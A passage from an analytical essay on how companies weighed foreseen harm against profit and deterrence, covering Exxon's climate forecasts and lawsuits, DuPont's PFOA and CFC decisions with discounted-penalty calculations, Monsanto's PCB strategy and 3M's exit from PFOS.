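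That was a reasonable position in 1982, but Exxon's own staff had identified a weakness in it. In the 1980 forecast, they estimated that a new energy technology would need about 50 years to win half of the market, and they expected carbon dioxide to double around 2060. If the world began replacing fossil fuels in 1980, the new technology would reach that share by 2030, but if it waited until about 2000 for proof of warming, the date would be 2050, only ten years before the doubling.

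The case for waiting also no longer held once the evidence arrived, which company scientists had correctly predicted would happen between 1995 and 2005. Yet Raymond still called the projections speculation in 1999, and in 2005 he told a television interviewer that science could not determine whether humans were causing the warming. A company sincerely waiting for proof would have changed its position in those years, so Raymond's statements are stronger evidence against ExxonMobil than anything it wrote in 1982.

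Another objection is that what Exxon knew was already public. One of Black's 1977 graphs came from a published paper, and the National Research Council, which advises the US government, had reviewed the science by 1979. Five of the 12 documents with testable forecasts were papers that company scientists had published. Governments could read all of this and did little, so they probably would not have acted decisively if Exxon had released another briefing.

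The objection weakens the claim that Exxon concealed the science. But few voters read geophysics journals, while Mobil and later ExxonMobil addressed them through newspaper advertisements. In 2017, Supran and Oreskes found that most of the two companies' public communications promoted doubt, although Exxon's internal documents and scientific papers overwhelmingly accepted that humans were warming the planet. The public did not know that the oil company's own experts agreed with other scientists. Nobody can measure how much sooner governments would have acted if this had been widely known.

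### The lawsuits in late 2026

ExxonMobil won an important early case when a judge dismissed New York's claim that the company had misled shareholders about the cost it assumed for future climate rules (Insurance Journal, 2020). The case concerned the company's accounting and did not settle whether it had deceived the public about the science.

Many other cases are still open. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and another oil company, Suncor, in 2018, and their suit has not reached trial. The US Supreme Court heard arguments in October 2026 over whether it can go ahead. The companies argue that only federal law can apply to emissions that cross state borders, and the Trump administration supports them. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case was about deception and not emissions. Several justices seemed unconvinced by the companies' broadest argument (Drugmand, 2026,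 *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*), and some doubted that the court should step in so early. The court had not ruled by early December. Its decision could determine what happens to more than two dozen similar claims (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).

State courts have meanwhile let some cases proceed. On 2 November a judge in Oregon rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit by Multnomah County (2026), which wants more than $51 billion from oil companies and trade associations. The county blames them for damage including a deadly heatwave in 2021. In Massachusetts, the attorney general's office disclosed new internal documents in its own case, as Kusnetz (2026) reported in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*. Lawsuits have helped make the company's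 records public, which may make it look worse than firms that nobody has sued.

Congress could end many of these cases. In September the House Judiciary Committee took up the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act, a Republican bill to protect fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits (Gustin, 2026, *Congressional Republicans Aim to Shield Fossil Fuel Companies From Climate Lawsuits*). A company that expects such protection has even less reason to fear penalties far in the future.

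That fear could not have had much influence in 1982 anyway. Even if Glaser's readers had known for certain that a court would award Multnomah County its full $51 billion in 2026, the award would have been worth about $830 million in 1982, discounted at the 9.8% a year used in the earlier example. If they had put the chance of losing at one in ten, the expected cost would have been about $83 million, divided among all the companies in the case. Dozens of other plaintiffs would raise the total, but nearly everyone who received the briefing would have retired long before the first payment was due.

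## Why did DuPont keep releasing a chemical it knew to be toxic?

Unlike Exxon, which had no cheap way to keep carbon dioxide out of the air, the chemical company DuPont had a way to destroy some of the toxic waste from its Teflon factory, and its managers had calculated the cost. The chemical was perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which DuPont called C-8. It belongs to a large family of "forever chemicals", or PFAS, which persist in the environment. DuPont began using it in 1951 to make the non-stick coating at Washington Works, a plant in West Virginia near the Ohio border. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the Ohio River, the air and unmarked landfills, according to Shapira and Zingales.

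Shapira and Zingales reconstructed DuPont's choices from thousands of internal documents that lawsuits had made public. They picked the company partly because it seemed an unlikely offender. It had a reputation for thinking long term, scored well on environmental measures and could easily afford to control its pollution.

### What DuPont knew by May 1984

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers at the plant, and a year later DuPont's laboratory reported that the chemical killed dogs. By then the company also knew that PFOA builds up in the body, which made small doses harder to dismiss. A person who drinks a little every day may take it in faster than the body removes it.

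In 1981, 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, told the company that the chemical had caused birth defects in rats. DuPont moved its exposed female employees to other work and monitored seven who were pregnant. Two of the seven babies had defects of the eyes or nostrils. Seven births are far too few to establish a cause, but the rate exceeded the 20% that DuPont's own guidelines classed as alarming. DuPont did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

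Later evidence was more reassuring. McKusick (1982), in *Meeting with 3M on C-8 (FC-143)*, told a DuPont colleague that four further animal studies, two from each company, had found no birth defects. DuPont then lifted its restrictions on women. By October 1983, Raines's *C-8 Environmental Status* (1983) listed "no known medical problems" from exposure, but managers still worried about the chemical building up in blood because nobody knew its long-term effects.

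McKusick and 3M's representatives planned to visit the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) together, and each company would hand over its two studies. DuPont was therefore willing to show the regulator animal results that cleared the chemical, but it withheld the findings about its workers' babies.

DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant. By 21 May 1984, it had results showing C-8 in the water systems of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio.

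### The meeting in Wilmington

Managers met at DuPont's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, the next day. According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont could stop using PFOA, keep using it and pay to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. It carried on and more than doubled production.

The main record of the discussion is Schmid's memo, *C-8 Meeting Summary* (1984). Schmid reported a consensus that C-8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". The charts from the meeting, which he attached, listed the chemical as moderately toxic but not as a cause of cancer or birth defects. They also gave it a half-life of two years in human blood, meaning the body takes that long to clear half of what it has absorbed.

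May 1984 is a weaker case than it first appears under the strict standard for foresight. DuPont had measured harm in animals and had reason to suspect harm in people, but the managers at the meeting had not concluded that the neighbours were probably getting sick. Shapira and Zingales found that the memo omitted key details about the chemical, so some managers may not have known how bad the evidence was. They also concede that the documents do not clearly show senior managers consciously deciding to hurt anyone. The evidence against DuPont is stronger from 1988, when the company learned that PFOA causes cancer in animals and might do so in humans, yet kept using it for another 25 years.

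The memo also records no decision to keep releasing C-8. Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to demand "total elimination" and the product group to reply that the business could not afford it. He thought DuPont would eventually eliminate all its C-8 emissions by some method, not yet developed, that would not hurt the business financially. The clean-up had no schedule, yet he also described a scheduled expansion that would raise one product line's air emissions from 12,000 to 25,200 pounds a year. EWG (2003), a campaign group that petitioned the EPA over the case, put the plant's total releases at about 37,000 pounds in 1984 and 86,806 pounds in 1999.

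Schmid's account of the motives is more damaging. The group agreed that the deciding issue would be "corporate image, and corporate liability". It counted only liability from that day forward, because DuPont was "already liable for the past 32 years of operation". These managers may have doubted that the chemical was hurting anyone, but they clearly expected that DuPont might be held liable for it.

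### The price of a cleaner factory

Shapira and Zingales put the profits at stake at $100 million to $200 million a year, a range they attribute to DuPont's managers. They assume these profits would grow with inflation until 2013 and discount them at 17.1%, a rate that includes an allowance for business risk. The discounted total is between $760 million and $1.5 billion in 1984 dollars, or about $1.1 billion on average.

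The cheapest remedy the managers discussed was to burn the chemical in the exhaust from the dryers. According to the meeting's charts, the equipment would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, adding about 15 cents to the cost of each pound of product. Shapira and Zingales discount the running costs at 5.6% (the 9.8% return on short-term government debt minus expected inflation of 4.2%) and calculate a total present value of $18.8 million. That is roughly the cost of building the equipment and running it forever. If DuPont had switched it off in 2013, the cost would have been nearer $15 million.

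Shapira and Zingales compare this cost with the harm to health, which they value at $369 million or more. The estimate covers only the 70,000 people in the six water districts closest to the plant, and only six diseases that an independent panel of scientists later linked to PFOA. For each year of exposure, they assume, for example, 21 extra cases of kidney cancer and about one of testicular cancer. The estimate leaves out damage to the environment and most of the suffering that illness causes. It may be less cautious than they suggest in one respect, because it doubles the risk of kidney cancer for everyone in the area, though some people drank much less of the chemical than others. But even if the harm were a tenth of their estimate, the equipment would still have been worth buying, provided it prevented most of that harm.

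On these figures, society was better off with Teflon than without it, even with no clean-up, because the $1.1 billion of profit exceeded the $369 million of harm. Society would have been better off still if DuPont had installed the equipment, which would have prevented much of the damage and left the company more than 98% of its profit.

Schmid wrote in the memo that none of the options was economically attractive to the business and that they put its long-term viability at risk, but added that the costs were small for the company as a whole. A cost of $1 million a year could hardly threaten a business that earned $100 million, so the $100 million probably covers much more of DuPont's Teflon sales than the one product line whose managers would have had to pay. If so, part of the problem was that DuPont left a bill it could easily afford with a unit that had a strong reason to resist paying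 it.

### What the penalties were worth in 1984

The deterrence rule shows whether a company that cared only about money would have paid for the equipment. Shapira and Zingales assume that DuPont's managers could foresee every penalty up to 2017 and were unsure only whether the company would be caught. They discount the payments at 9.8% a year. The calculation below follows their method and counts the $350 million health programme as if DuPont had paid it all in 2005, because that is the only way to reach their total.

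| Payment | Year | Amount | Divided by | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine from West Virginia | 1997 | $0.2 million | 3.4 | $0.1 million |
| Settlement over drinking water | 2005 | $107 million | 7.1 | $15.0 million |
| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | $350 million | 7.1 | $49.1 million |
| EPA settlement for withholding information | 2005 | $16.5 million | 7.1 | $2.3 million |
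| Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | 2017 | $670.7 million | 21.9 | $30.7 million |
| Total | | $1,144 million | | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. If the loss of reputation is set at zero, the chance of punishment at which the equipment just pays for itself is

π = 18.8 / 97 ≈ 19%

A manager who thought punishment was less likely than this would save shareholders money by not installing the equipment. Stopping production made no financial sense, because even if punishment were certain, it would have cost less than a tenth of the profits.

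The 19% is less exact than it looks. Half of the $97 million comes from the health programme, and if DuPont had paid for that in 2017 instead of 2005, the break-even chance of punishment would be 29%. The calculation also assumes that the equipment would have spared DuPont every penalty, which it could not have done, because the company was already liable for three decades of pollution and burning the exhaust would not have reduced what went into the river. (DuPont planned to reduce that separately by using a different chemical in another process.) If the equipment had prevented only half of the penalties, the break-even chance would be 39%. But Raines had earlier put the running cost at just $300,000 a year, which would lower the break-even chance to about 7%.

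Most of these corrections strengthen the main conclusion, that a purely profit-seeking company had little financial reason to clean up.

### What delay did to the threat

The law eventually made DuPont pay more than $1.1 billion, about three times Shapira and Zingales's estimate of the harm to health, though the two sums are not directly comparable because only one is in 1984 dollars. The penalties failed to deter DuPont in 1984 mainly because they were so far in the future.

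Shapira and Zingales test this by moving the payments ten years earlier. The penalties are then worth $255 million in 1984, and the break-even chance falls from 19% to 7.4%. They did not calculate what would have happened if DuPont had paid everything by 1994, but the same method gives an answer:

$1,144 million / 1.098^10 ≈ $450 million

The equipment would then have been worth buying if managers had put the chance of punishment at just over 4%. With the actual delay, they had to put it almost five times as high, though the size of the penalties and the secrecy around the chemical are the same in both calculations.

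The discount rate matters too, and Shapira and Zingales chose a fairly low one. Ten-year government bonds paid 13.5% in May 1984. At that rate, the discounted penalties fall to about $43 million and the discounted cost of the equipment to about $12 million, so the break-even chance rises to 27%.

DuPont's successors have continued to pay since 2017. In June 2026 Chemours, to which DuPont had transferred its Teflon business, agreed to a federal settlement worth about $450 million over PFAS pollution in three states (Daly 2026, *US says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M to settle 'forever chemicals'*). Most of the money is for clean drinking water and pollution controls, and only $22.5 million is a fine. Chemours may continue to make PFAS.

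In September, Chemours, DuPont and another successor, Corteva, settled with North Carolina and 11 local bodies. Claims Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026) reports a $455 million settlement, while Law360's *DuPont, Spinoffs Ink Historic $590M PFAS Deal In NC* puts the whole deal at $590 million.

By the larger figure, the two settlements of 2026 add about $1.04 billion, nearly doubling the bill up to 2017. They cover other PFAS chemicals and other plants, so only part of that money relates to the choice made in 1984. Even if all of it did, and the companies paid the full amount at once, it would add only about $20 million to the penalties as seen from 1984, after discounting over 42 years. The break-even chance would fall from 19% to 16%. Lowering it to 10% would take roughly $4.6 billion on top of the payments up to 2017.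 Later settlements can do a great deal for the people who need clean water, but they could hardly have changed DuPont's decision in 1984.

### How likely did punishment look?

Nobody knows how likely DuPont's managers thought they were to be caught. Shapira and Zingales infer that the managers put the chance below 19%, partly from how rarely chemical companies reported problems. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that disclosed risks they had failed to report. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

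The law made it easy for DuPont to stay silent about PFOA's dangers. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, treated chemicals already in use as safe until someone showed otherwise. The EPA could demand tests of PFOA only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and DuPont and 3M held most of that evidence. Companies had a duty to report substantial risks, but they could tell themselves that the risks they had found were not substantial. Congress partly corrected the law in 2016 by requiring the EPA to assess existing chemicals as well as new ones.

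DuPont also worked to keep the odds of being caught low. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure to PFOA, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer held workshops on what employees should avoid writing down about the chemical. In 1994, recipients of one internal memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding. DuPont also used several names for PFOA in its reports to regulators, which made the reports harder to connect.

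The Tennants were farmers whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill. When they complained, state regulators told them that they were not looking after the animals properly. DuPont and the regulator later appointed a team to investigate, and it raised the acceptable level of PFOA from DuPont's own guideline of 1 part per billion to 150. The EPA's recent limit for drinking water is 4 parts per trillion, 37,500 times stricter. The head of the team destroyed her notes, but a judge had her deleted files recovered, and they showed that she had originally favoured 1 part per billion. The state official who signed an early agreement with DuPont then joined the consulting firm that DuPont paid to carry it out.

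Shapira and Zingales also argue that DuPont's eventual payment depended on four events that might easily not have happened. The Tennants had a family connection to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. Bilott obtained candid emails from DuPont's own lawyer, who had not realized that they would stay on the company's servers. When residents won $70 million in the drinking water case, Bilott's team used the money to pay people $400 each for a blood test and an interview. About 65,000 took part, and that study led to the lawsuits that DuPont settled in 2017. If each of the four events had an independent 50% chance, all of them would happen only about 6% of the time.

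This last argument is the weakest because it is based on the odds of one particular route to punishment. Almost any actual sequence of events looks improbable if one multiplies the probabilities of its steps. Another lawyer, another state or a talkative employee might have exposed DuPont instead. The emails and the blood study also increased the penalties more than the chance of detection, and these are separate factors in the deterrence rule.

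It is also unclear how worried the managers were. Shapira and Zingales quote DuPont insiders calling PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but date the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. Still, given the record of weak enforcement, a manager in 1984 could plausibly have put the chance of a large penalty below one in five.

The 1984 calculation explains much less of what DuPont did after 2000. The Tennants had sued by then, so the company could no longer count on remaining undetected and could expect any legal liability to come much sooner. Its own lawyer complained in an email that it would rather "save some money" than do what was right. When 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA, DuPont began to produce its own, and it did not give the chemical up until 2013. It may have continued because stopping would have ended all the earnings that depended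 on PFOA, or because it had denied the problem for so long that any sudden change would have looked like an admission of guilt. The 1984 figures cannot settle which mattered more.

### Reputation came too late

DuPont's managers had discussed the company's image in 1984, so they knew bad publicity was a risk. But the national press took little notice of PFOA until about 2003. Around the plant, people who spoke out often suffered more than the company did. DuPont was the area's largest employer and the local newspapers' main advertiser. People at church shunned the Tennants, and customers walked out of restaurants when the family came in. A teacher who led the drinking water lawsuit testified that a man had phoned the teacher's wife to ask whether the couple would support the caller's family if he lost his job.

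The same dependence kept DuPont's staff from speaking out publicly. Scientists, lawyers and managers knew about PFOA, and some objected internally, but none went to the regulator. One later explained that he would not go against the employer whose pay supported his family. The employee whose report helped expose the problem worked for 3M.

Shapira and Zingales also searched news coverage from 1984 to 2015 to find out what happened to the executives who had sent or received the documents, and to all 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984. There is no evidence that the board took part in the PFOA decision, but investors might still have blamed directors for failing to prevent it. By 2003, 19 of the 29 had died or retired, and the press did not connect the other ten with the pollution. Richard Heckert, a vice chairman in 1984, later ran the company and was remembered in an obituary for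 his environmental leadership. Chad Holliday, chief executive for most of the 2000s, when the scandal broke, later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell, which both cited his commitment to sustainability.

Shapira and Zingales found only one executive from the 1980s mentioned in the coverage of PFOA, the chief medical officer Bruce Karrh, who had to testify in the lawsuits. In 1981 he had warned the head of the Teflon business about the birth defects in rats.

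## When have firms given up a dangerous product?

In March 1988, less than four years after its managers met in Wilmington to discuss C-8, DuPont, by then chaired by Richard Heckert, announced that it would stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). It sold these chemicals as Freon for use in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and electronics, and they brought in $600 million a year. DuPont went on using C-8 for another 25 years, so a change of heart does not explain the decision well. The two chemicals differed in what the company stood to lose by giving them up.

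### DuPont's promise about the ozone layer

For decades CFCs seemed unusually safe, since they do not burn and are not poisonous in normal use. Then in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine there. The reactions that destroy ozone do not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer. It would also recover slowly, because nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

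DuPont owned almost a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. In 1975, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), company officials promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Meanwhile, DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into university research, and DuPont asked Congress to delay any rules for two or three years until the results came in. The promise did not define credible research or a significant threat, so DuPont could decide when the evidence was good enough.

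Customers acted on CFCs faster than scientists did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them in its spray cans. Other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Concern for reputation usually does little to stop firms from harming outsiders, but it worked here, probably because everyone lives under the ozone layer and shoppers could switch to another kind of spray or a roll-on at little cost, which they could not do with refrigerators.

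The US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. European governments refused to do the same, so producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other US producers lost 20% of the world market because of the American ban. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, and CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation for more than a decade. DuPont was then determined that any further rules should also bind its foreign competitors.

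### The abandoned search for a substitute

By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* reports that the company spent $70 million on this research over about five years, while other estimates are as low as $3 million or $4 million a year. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences had lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. Heckert later wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

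The lower forecasts were a fair reason to keep the factories open but a much weaker reason to end the research, since the scientists had revised their estimate once and might do so again. Even by Falkner's figure, the research had cost about $14 million a year, a little over 2% of DuPont's 1988 CFC sales. Continuing it was a cheap precaution, like burning the exhaust in the C-8 case, and DuPont declined to pay for either. If the research had continued, substitutes might have been ready several years sooner.

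### What changed in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and researchers argued about whether CFCs or some natural process had caused it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began their own assessment, using models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. They found that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tried.

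The company clearly foresaw the harm, since its own scientists forecast it and senior managers read and accepted the forecast. Yet the scientists recommended only that the world hold production at its existing level, which would have let the damage continue at a steadier pace. EPA officials were saying at the time that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up.

In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. It kept selling them, much as AI firms that call for regulation keep selling their models, so it had not yet restrained itself. But Falkner writes that by supporting limits DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united opposition to them. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century.

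DuPont also had a selfish reason to prefer a treaty. Steed and the director of the industry's lobbying group believed that strict American rules would come unless the industry acted first. DuPont might have lost customers to ICI and Atochem under another purely American law, as it had under the aerosol ban.

### How a ban can make money

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported limits on CFCs because it expected to earn more from the substitutes. The most common CFCs had become a bulk commodity that DuPont could sell to large customers only at a substantial discount. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them also required difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep out most smaller competitors.

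Customers could afford the higher price but had no reason to pay it voluntarily. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs. A substitute that cost ten times as much would add $18 to the refrigerator's price, less than 4%, and few buyers would notice if every refrigerator went up that much. But a manufacturer that switched alone would have to charge $18 more than its competitors for a refrigerator that cooled no better.

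A producer gains from a ban when

m_s × q_s − k > m_c × q_c

where m is the profit on each kilogram before the cost of new plants and research, q is the number of kilograms sold in a year, and k is the yearly cost of those plants and research. The letters s and c stand for the substitute and the CFCs. With invented but plausible figures, a producer might make 5 cents a kilogram on CFCs and $1 a kilogram on the substitute, with new plants and research costing $15 million a year.

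| Situation | Yearly sales | Producer's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sells CFCs | 100 million kg of CFCs | $5 million |
| The producer switches alone | 1 million kg of substitute | −$14 million |
| A ban makes everyone switch | 30 million kg of substitute | $15 million |

The ban triples the producer's profit even though its sales fall by 70%. Without the ban, the same investment loses money. A producer in this position has good reason to lobby for a rule and to wait for it before acting. DuPont did something close to this between 1986 and 1988, when it spent a smaller share of its CFC sales on research into substitutes than it typically spent on research across the company. The spending jumped only after the treaty, to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, according to Falkner.

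Small firms, especially in developing countries, could not expect to gain from a ban because they had little chance of making the new chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe called the alliance between environmentalists and companies that stand to gain from a rule, such as DuPont, "the green and the greedy." They doubted that such an alliance would form as easily over climate change, because the costs of preventing it would fall heavily on particular industries. Exxon, for example, had no advantage over other firms in selling a replacement for oil.

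### Three weeks in March

The treaty required CFCs to be cut by half, and DuPont was at first unwilling to go further. Early in March 1988, Heckert said that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Three senators had recently written to remind the company of its old promise. Then on 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over parts of the United States and Europe. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended ending almost all CFC production, and senior managers agreed in less than a week.

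DuPont officials insisted that science alone had persuaded them. One official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision that week. That may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers had settled the financial question in 1986, when they began to move towards substitutes, and that the new findings only sped up that move. Managers also knew that the panel's report would soon bring stricter rules. The company's vice president for external affairs warned colleagues that if DuPont hesitated, a competitor might announce a withdrawal first and take the credit.

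Falkner adds that the report did not require any particular policy. DuPont could have kept defending the treaty as a sensible compromise, as most companies that used CFCs did.

DuPont's response to events in 1980 helps separate the effect of science from that of profit. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted ozone depletion of 16%, and the EPA proposed to restrict CFCs in other products and eventually ban them. DuPont helped set up a lobbying group to resist. A prediction is weaker evidence than a measured loss, which may partly explain why DuPont resisted in 1980 but gave up CFCs in 1988. But the American rules proposed in 1980 would have left foreign competitors free, whereas by 1988 there was an international treaty and DuPont had a plan for what to sell next. DuPont was willing to give up CFCs because of these commercial prospects, though better science explains the timing.

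Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, behaved similarly. It was moving out of cheap bulk chemicals and into more profitable specialties, and CFCs brought in only 0.5% of its revenue. Hoechst decided to leave the business in December 1988, when a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, and in 1994 it became the first chemical company to stop production. Falkner notes that the decision came well before the height of Greenpeace's campaign against the company. Its managers did not want more bad publicity over such a small product.

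DuPont's later lobbying also fits the economic account. In 1991 it urged the EPA to end CFC production sooner. It had also resisted limits on HCFCs, a group of substitutes it planned to sell that do less damage to the ozone layer than CFCs. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway and taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce. DuPont had expected electronics companies to buy a new solvent, but they learned to clean circuit boards with water or to skip the cleaning. The ban created a market for substitutes, as DuPont had predicted, but the company got less of it than it had expected.

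### Did DuPont keep its word?

The same history looks worse when judged ethically. DuPont had promised the public and Congress that it would stop making CFCs if the evidence showed a serious threat. The ozone hole appeared in 1985 and DuPont's own scientists confirmed the danger in 1986, yet the company was still refusing to stop in early March 1988 and was still making CFCs in the mid-1990s. Its claims about substitutes also shifted with its interests. When it wanted to avoid regulation, it said no substitute could compete, when it wanted a treaty, it said it could develop them, and when it wanted to keep selling CFCs, it said they were not ready for every use.

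On this reading, DuPont put its shareholders first throughout and used its promise to buy time. It could easily have afforded to do better, since CFCs were only about 2% of its sales. DuPont wrote in 1992 that ending production would have "no meaningful impact on our financial results". It explained, correctly, that governments and customers still wanted CFCs to service existing equipment. By the mid-1990s it had cut production for sale by 75% and was making less than the treaty allowed.

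Critics can also contrast DuPont, which sold its CFC substitutes for profit, with AT&T, IBM and other electronics companies, which gave their methods for replacing CFCs to anyone who wanted them. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the electronics companies made their money from telephones and computers and lost little by sharing a cleaning method.

A company that makes a promise like DuPont's should publish in advance the evidence that would oblige it to stop, so that it cannot raise the standard later. In 1975, for instance, DuPont could have named a specific measured loss of ozone. But if DuPont had stopped alone, competitors with spare capacity could have supplied many of its customers. It would have done better to promise to continue its research on substitutes and to support a rule for all producers as soon as the evidence met the published standard. Both would have cost much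 less than closing its factories.

Maxwell and Briscoe largely agree with the ethical critic about DuPont's motives. They explain how protecting the ozone layer became profitable, and the critic objects that DuPont waited until then to do it.

### Monsanto's partial retreat

Monsanto could blame competition less easily than DuPont could, because it was the only American maker of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). It sold these oily, fire-resistant chemicals under the name Aroclor. Electrical companies filled transformers and capacitors with them, and other customers used them in hydraulic fluids, carbonless copy paper and paint, including swimming pool paint.

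In September 1969 five Monsanto employees met to decide what to do about the PCBs that scientists were finding in fish, shrimp and eagles. According to Monsanto's *Minutes of Aroclor "Ad Hoc" Committee* (1969), they agreed to aim for continued sales and profits, allow the development of new uses, and protect the company's image. They noted that PCBs "may be a global contaminant". One of Monsanto's PCB products had killed shrimp within 18 days at 5 parts per billion, and the river below the company's plant in Pensacola, Florida, had contained 42. That plant had stopped using the chemical at once, but the committee saw "little object in going to expensive extremes" to clean up the factories that made PCBs while customers were releasing far more.

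Farrar, Hodges and colleagues (1969) were more pessimistic a month later in *Report of Aroclor "Ad Hoc" Committee*. They thought that no action was likely to stop evidence from growing against Aroclor 1254 and 1260, two of the most heavily chlorinated grades. They expected this evidence to show contamination of human food, deaths of some marine species and the "possible extinction of several species of fish eating birds". They also thought that no amount of policing could keep these grades from contaminating the environment. Yet they recommended steps to prolong the sale of both.

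By the standard used here, Monsanto foresaw serious harm to wildlife. It did not clearly foresee illness in people, because the committee believed that PCBs were safe for humans at reasonable levels of exposure. Besides aiming to protect the company's image, the committee recognized a responsibility to prevent or control contamination. It recommended that Monsanto warn every customer who bought the two grades, because it feared that the company "could be considered derelict, morally if not legally," if it kept quiet.

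Senior managers then considered four options, probably in November 1969. They appear in Monsanto's *PCB Presentation to Corporate Development Committee*:

1. Do nothing and react to events.
2. Leave the PCB business altogether.
3. Stop making Aroclor 1254 and 1260.
4. Draw up a separate plan for each type of customer.

The presenters called the first option unacceptable on legal and moral grounds, and also "the quickest route to being forced out of business". They rejected the second because customers needed PCBs and because there was "selfishly too much Monsanto profit to go out". PCBs brought in $22 million a year in sales and $10 million in gross profit. The presenters preferred the fourth option, which would cost a little over $1 million. If the trouble stayed confined to the two worst grades, they saw a 70% chance of keeping or replacing $20.3 million of the sales. If it spread to other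 grades, they saw a 60% chance of saving about $10 million. In the better case, Monsanto could show that it was acting responsibly and lose only about 8% of its PCB sales.

Senior managers at first went further than the presenters had asked and decided to plan an end to both grades, according to a follow-up memo (Monsanto, 1970). General Electric, a major customer, objected in January 1970. It argued that the evidence was inadequate and that fires and explosions in electrical equipment were a greater danger than pollution. It also offered to have one of its officers state publicly that a shortage would cause serious power blackouts. The memo then recommended changing the strategy of ending production of the two grades.

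General Electric had a point, since PCBs did make transformers safer. Using them in sealed equipment was far easier to justify than using them in swimming pool paint, and Monsanto roughly followed that distinction. It planned to end or replace the uses it could not control, including coatings, sealants, hydraulic fluids and copy paper, by July 1971. Those uses brought in $6.1 million a year, more than a quarter of PCB sales. Monsanto also reduced the PCBs in the waste water from its plant in Sauget, Illinois, from 700 pounds a day in April 1969 to 65 pounds in the spring of 1970, and made a similar cut of 90% at its plant in Anniston, Alabama. These reductions were real, but they began only after decades of pollution.

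The availability of substitutes largely explains which uses Monsanto gave up. The company had replacements for most of them, or expected to have them soon, while capacitor makers had none. Fear of regulators and lawsuits explains why it acted at all in 1969. The committee had worried that checking outside scientists' samples "tightens any possible legal cases against us", because a positive result would rule out the defence that the contamination was something else.

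Monsanto found another way to deal with that fear. In the 1970s it refused to sell customers bulk PCBs unless they promised to cover its costs in any future litigation, according to *Managing and Mitigating the U.S. PCB Litigation Risk*, by Bayer, which now owns Monsanto. Monsanto evidently expected to be sued. Six companies that accounted for about 93% of PCB sales signed such agreements. The agreements gave customers a reason to prevent leaks, since they could expect to pay for them. But they also reduced the legal penalty that Monsanto itself expected to bear, which made it less risky to go on selling.

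The protection has been incomplete. In 2020 Bayer announced a $650 million settlement with about 2,500 local governments, and Monsanto has sued its former customers in Missouri to make them honour the agreements.

Monsanto stopped making PCBs in 1977, a year after Congress ordered a ban in the Toxic Substances Control Act. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, describes the decision as voluntary because it came two years before the EPA's ban. Monsanto's earlier decision to stop selling PCBs for paints and copy paper is better evidence of restraint, because the final exit only came sooner than the law required.

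### 3M leaves and DuPont steps in

On 16 May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS), a PFAS chemical in its Scotchgard stain repellent and in some firefighting foams. It was also giving up PFOA, which it had supplied to DuPont for Teflon. Higgins (2003) noted that the decision surprised many people in the industry. Of the three withdrawals, this one looks most like a firm restraining itself, because no law required it and no treaty guaranteed 3M a market for replacements.

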